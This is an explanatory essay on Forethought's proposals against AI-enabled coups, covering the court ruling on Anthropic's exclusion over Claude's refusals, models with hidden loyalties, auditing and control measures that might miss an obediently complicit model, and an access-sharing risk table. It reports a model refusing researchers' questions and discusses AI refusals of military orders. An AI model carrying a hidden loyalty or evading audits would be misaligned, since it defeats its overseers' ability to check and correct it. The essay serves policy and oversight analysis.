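The most direct protection is an AI that refuses to help with a coup, because its controllers could no longer assume it will always obey. Its refusal would replace that of soldiers who won't fire and officials who won't sign. But the law is often unclear, especially in a constitutional crisis. If the AI deferred to a committee or followed the unstated intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people could stage the coup. Forethought suggests testing models on enormous numbers of difficult cases before they get any power.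 It also suggests a simpler rule that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

The September ruling against Anthropic made it harder to sell an army a model that might refuse its requests. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included an agency's complaint that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions. The judges accepted that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, and that this was a security risk even if Anthropic meant no harm. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that they thought Anthropic's training of the model could constrain the military even if the company had no access to it afterwards. The Pentagon can therefore exclude a supplier because of how its model behaves, and National Law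 Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests the same reasoning could apply to other American companies.

The worry about refusals in battle is fair, because a weapon that stops working over a mistaken legal judgment could get its own side killed. But one careful company gives little protection if a government can always switch to a supplier whose AI doesn't refuse. Legislation that set the same minimum standard for every supplier would work better, though a legislature controlled by the president's party might not pass it.

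Having several military suppliers protects a government from any one company. No company could then subvert the whole army, and each could use its AI to check the others' systems for hidden loyalties. The suppliers would have to use different AI to design their products, or they might all inherit the same hidden loyalty. This safeguard is weakest when one company is far ahead, which is the case that matters most, because the others can't match its systems or check them. It also does little to protect citizens from a government that controls all the weapons. To protect them, Forethought proposes dividing command among many officers, or requiring several people to approve large operations.

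A single national project would remove the competing suppliers. Forethought acknowledges that the advantages include less pressure to race, more money for safety and better protection against theft. But nobody outside the project would understand its AI well enough to check it, and one flaw or hidden loyalty could affect everything the government used. Forethought would accept such a project only if other dangers made it necessary, and would then want courts, legislators and preferably allied countries to oversee it.

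Disclosure would help everyone else respond in time. Forethought wants companies to report what their internal models can do, who is using them and how much computing power each user gets. This would reveal an executive who had secretly set thousands of copies of a model to work on a private project. But if companies published everything, rivals would also learn what was possible, and a foreign government could be frightened into attacking. A company might therefore give the details only to auditors, legislators from all the main parties and many of its own staff. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help if the company lied.

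Companies have begun to promise outside scrutiny. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having independent evaluators embedded in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the timetable they agreed on 3 December:

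- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for its internal controls.
- By the same date, it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

The controls in the White House statement are meant to stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways. They guard against AI that disobeys, so they might not catch an AI that obediently helped the company's chief executive plan a coup. To catch the chief executive, evaluators would need to see who was using the models and for what, and be free to tell someone outside the company. To find a hidden loyalty in a model, they might also need the training data and code. They would also need protection from being dismissed by the company for their findings, which is hard to guarantee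 under a voluntary promise.

A determined ruler could try to remove any of these safeguards. Forethought argues that some can be removed only with the consent of others, since a government can't, for example, change a supplier's terms of service by itself. The Anthropic dispute weakens that example, because the Pentagon found other suppliers and punished the one that held out. Forethought argues more convincingly that many people who would take power if it were easy wouldn't spend years removing obstacles, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent many attempts. Leaders also have a selfish reason to support safeguards now, while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power.

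### Wide access or narrow access

Sharing a powerful model with more people makes it harder for one of them to dominate the rest, but also makes it more likely that one of them will misuse or lose it. To illustrate, suppose each body with access has a 5 per cent chance of trying to seize power and a 1 per cent chance of letting a dangerous capability reach terrorists. An attempt to seize power succeeds unless another body with the same AI stops it, and each of the others has an 80 per cent chance of doing so.

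| Independent bodies with access | Chance that one seizes power | Chance of a dangerous leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 3% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 10% |

If a leak and a coup would be equally bad, it is best for three bodies to have access. The second and third provide most of the protection against a coup, and each one after that mainly adds to the risk of a leak. If a leak would be ten times as bad as a coup, as it might be with the design of a new plague, adding even a second body does more harm than good. If a leak would do almost no harm, everyone should have access.

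Forethought accordingly recommends different rules for different abilities:

- The public should get AI that is good at strategy and general intellectual work, wherever possible. If that is too risky, all political parties, auditors and trusted foreign governments should have it.
- The people who protect critical systems should get hacking abilities first, and others later.
- A company's staff and auditors should have its best AI for AI research, so that no executive can use it to hide a loyalty that they couldn't find.
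- Very few people should have AI that designs weapons, but several government bodies should oversee them.

The last rule partly resolves the conflict, because an overseer doesn't need to use the model. Legislators, judges and auditors could read records of what others asked it to do, and certain requests could require several people's approval. This would let more people notice and object to misuse without giving them the ability to build a weapon. The overseers would need good AI of their own to understand the records, and somebody would have to make sure the holder couldn't falsify them.

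Forethought points out that barring everyone from using a dangerous ability works only if nobody can get around the restriction. If one executive can remove it, that executive becomes the only person with access, while everyone else may believe that nobody has it.

Access also has to include computing power. A legislature with the same model as the president but a thousandth of the chips could ask it far fewer questions, and would lose any contest that depended on running many copies.

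The calculation above also assumes that the bodies are independent, and their independence matters more than their number. In June 2026 a single government order led Anthropic to switch off the newest version of Mythos for every organisation it had approved. If one company or official can cut off everyone on an access list, the list offers little protection against that company or official.
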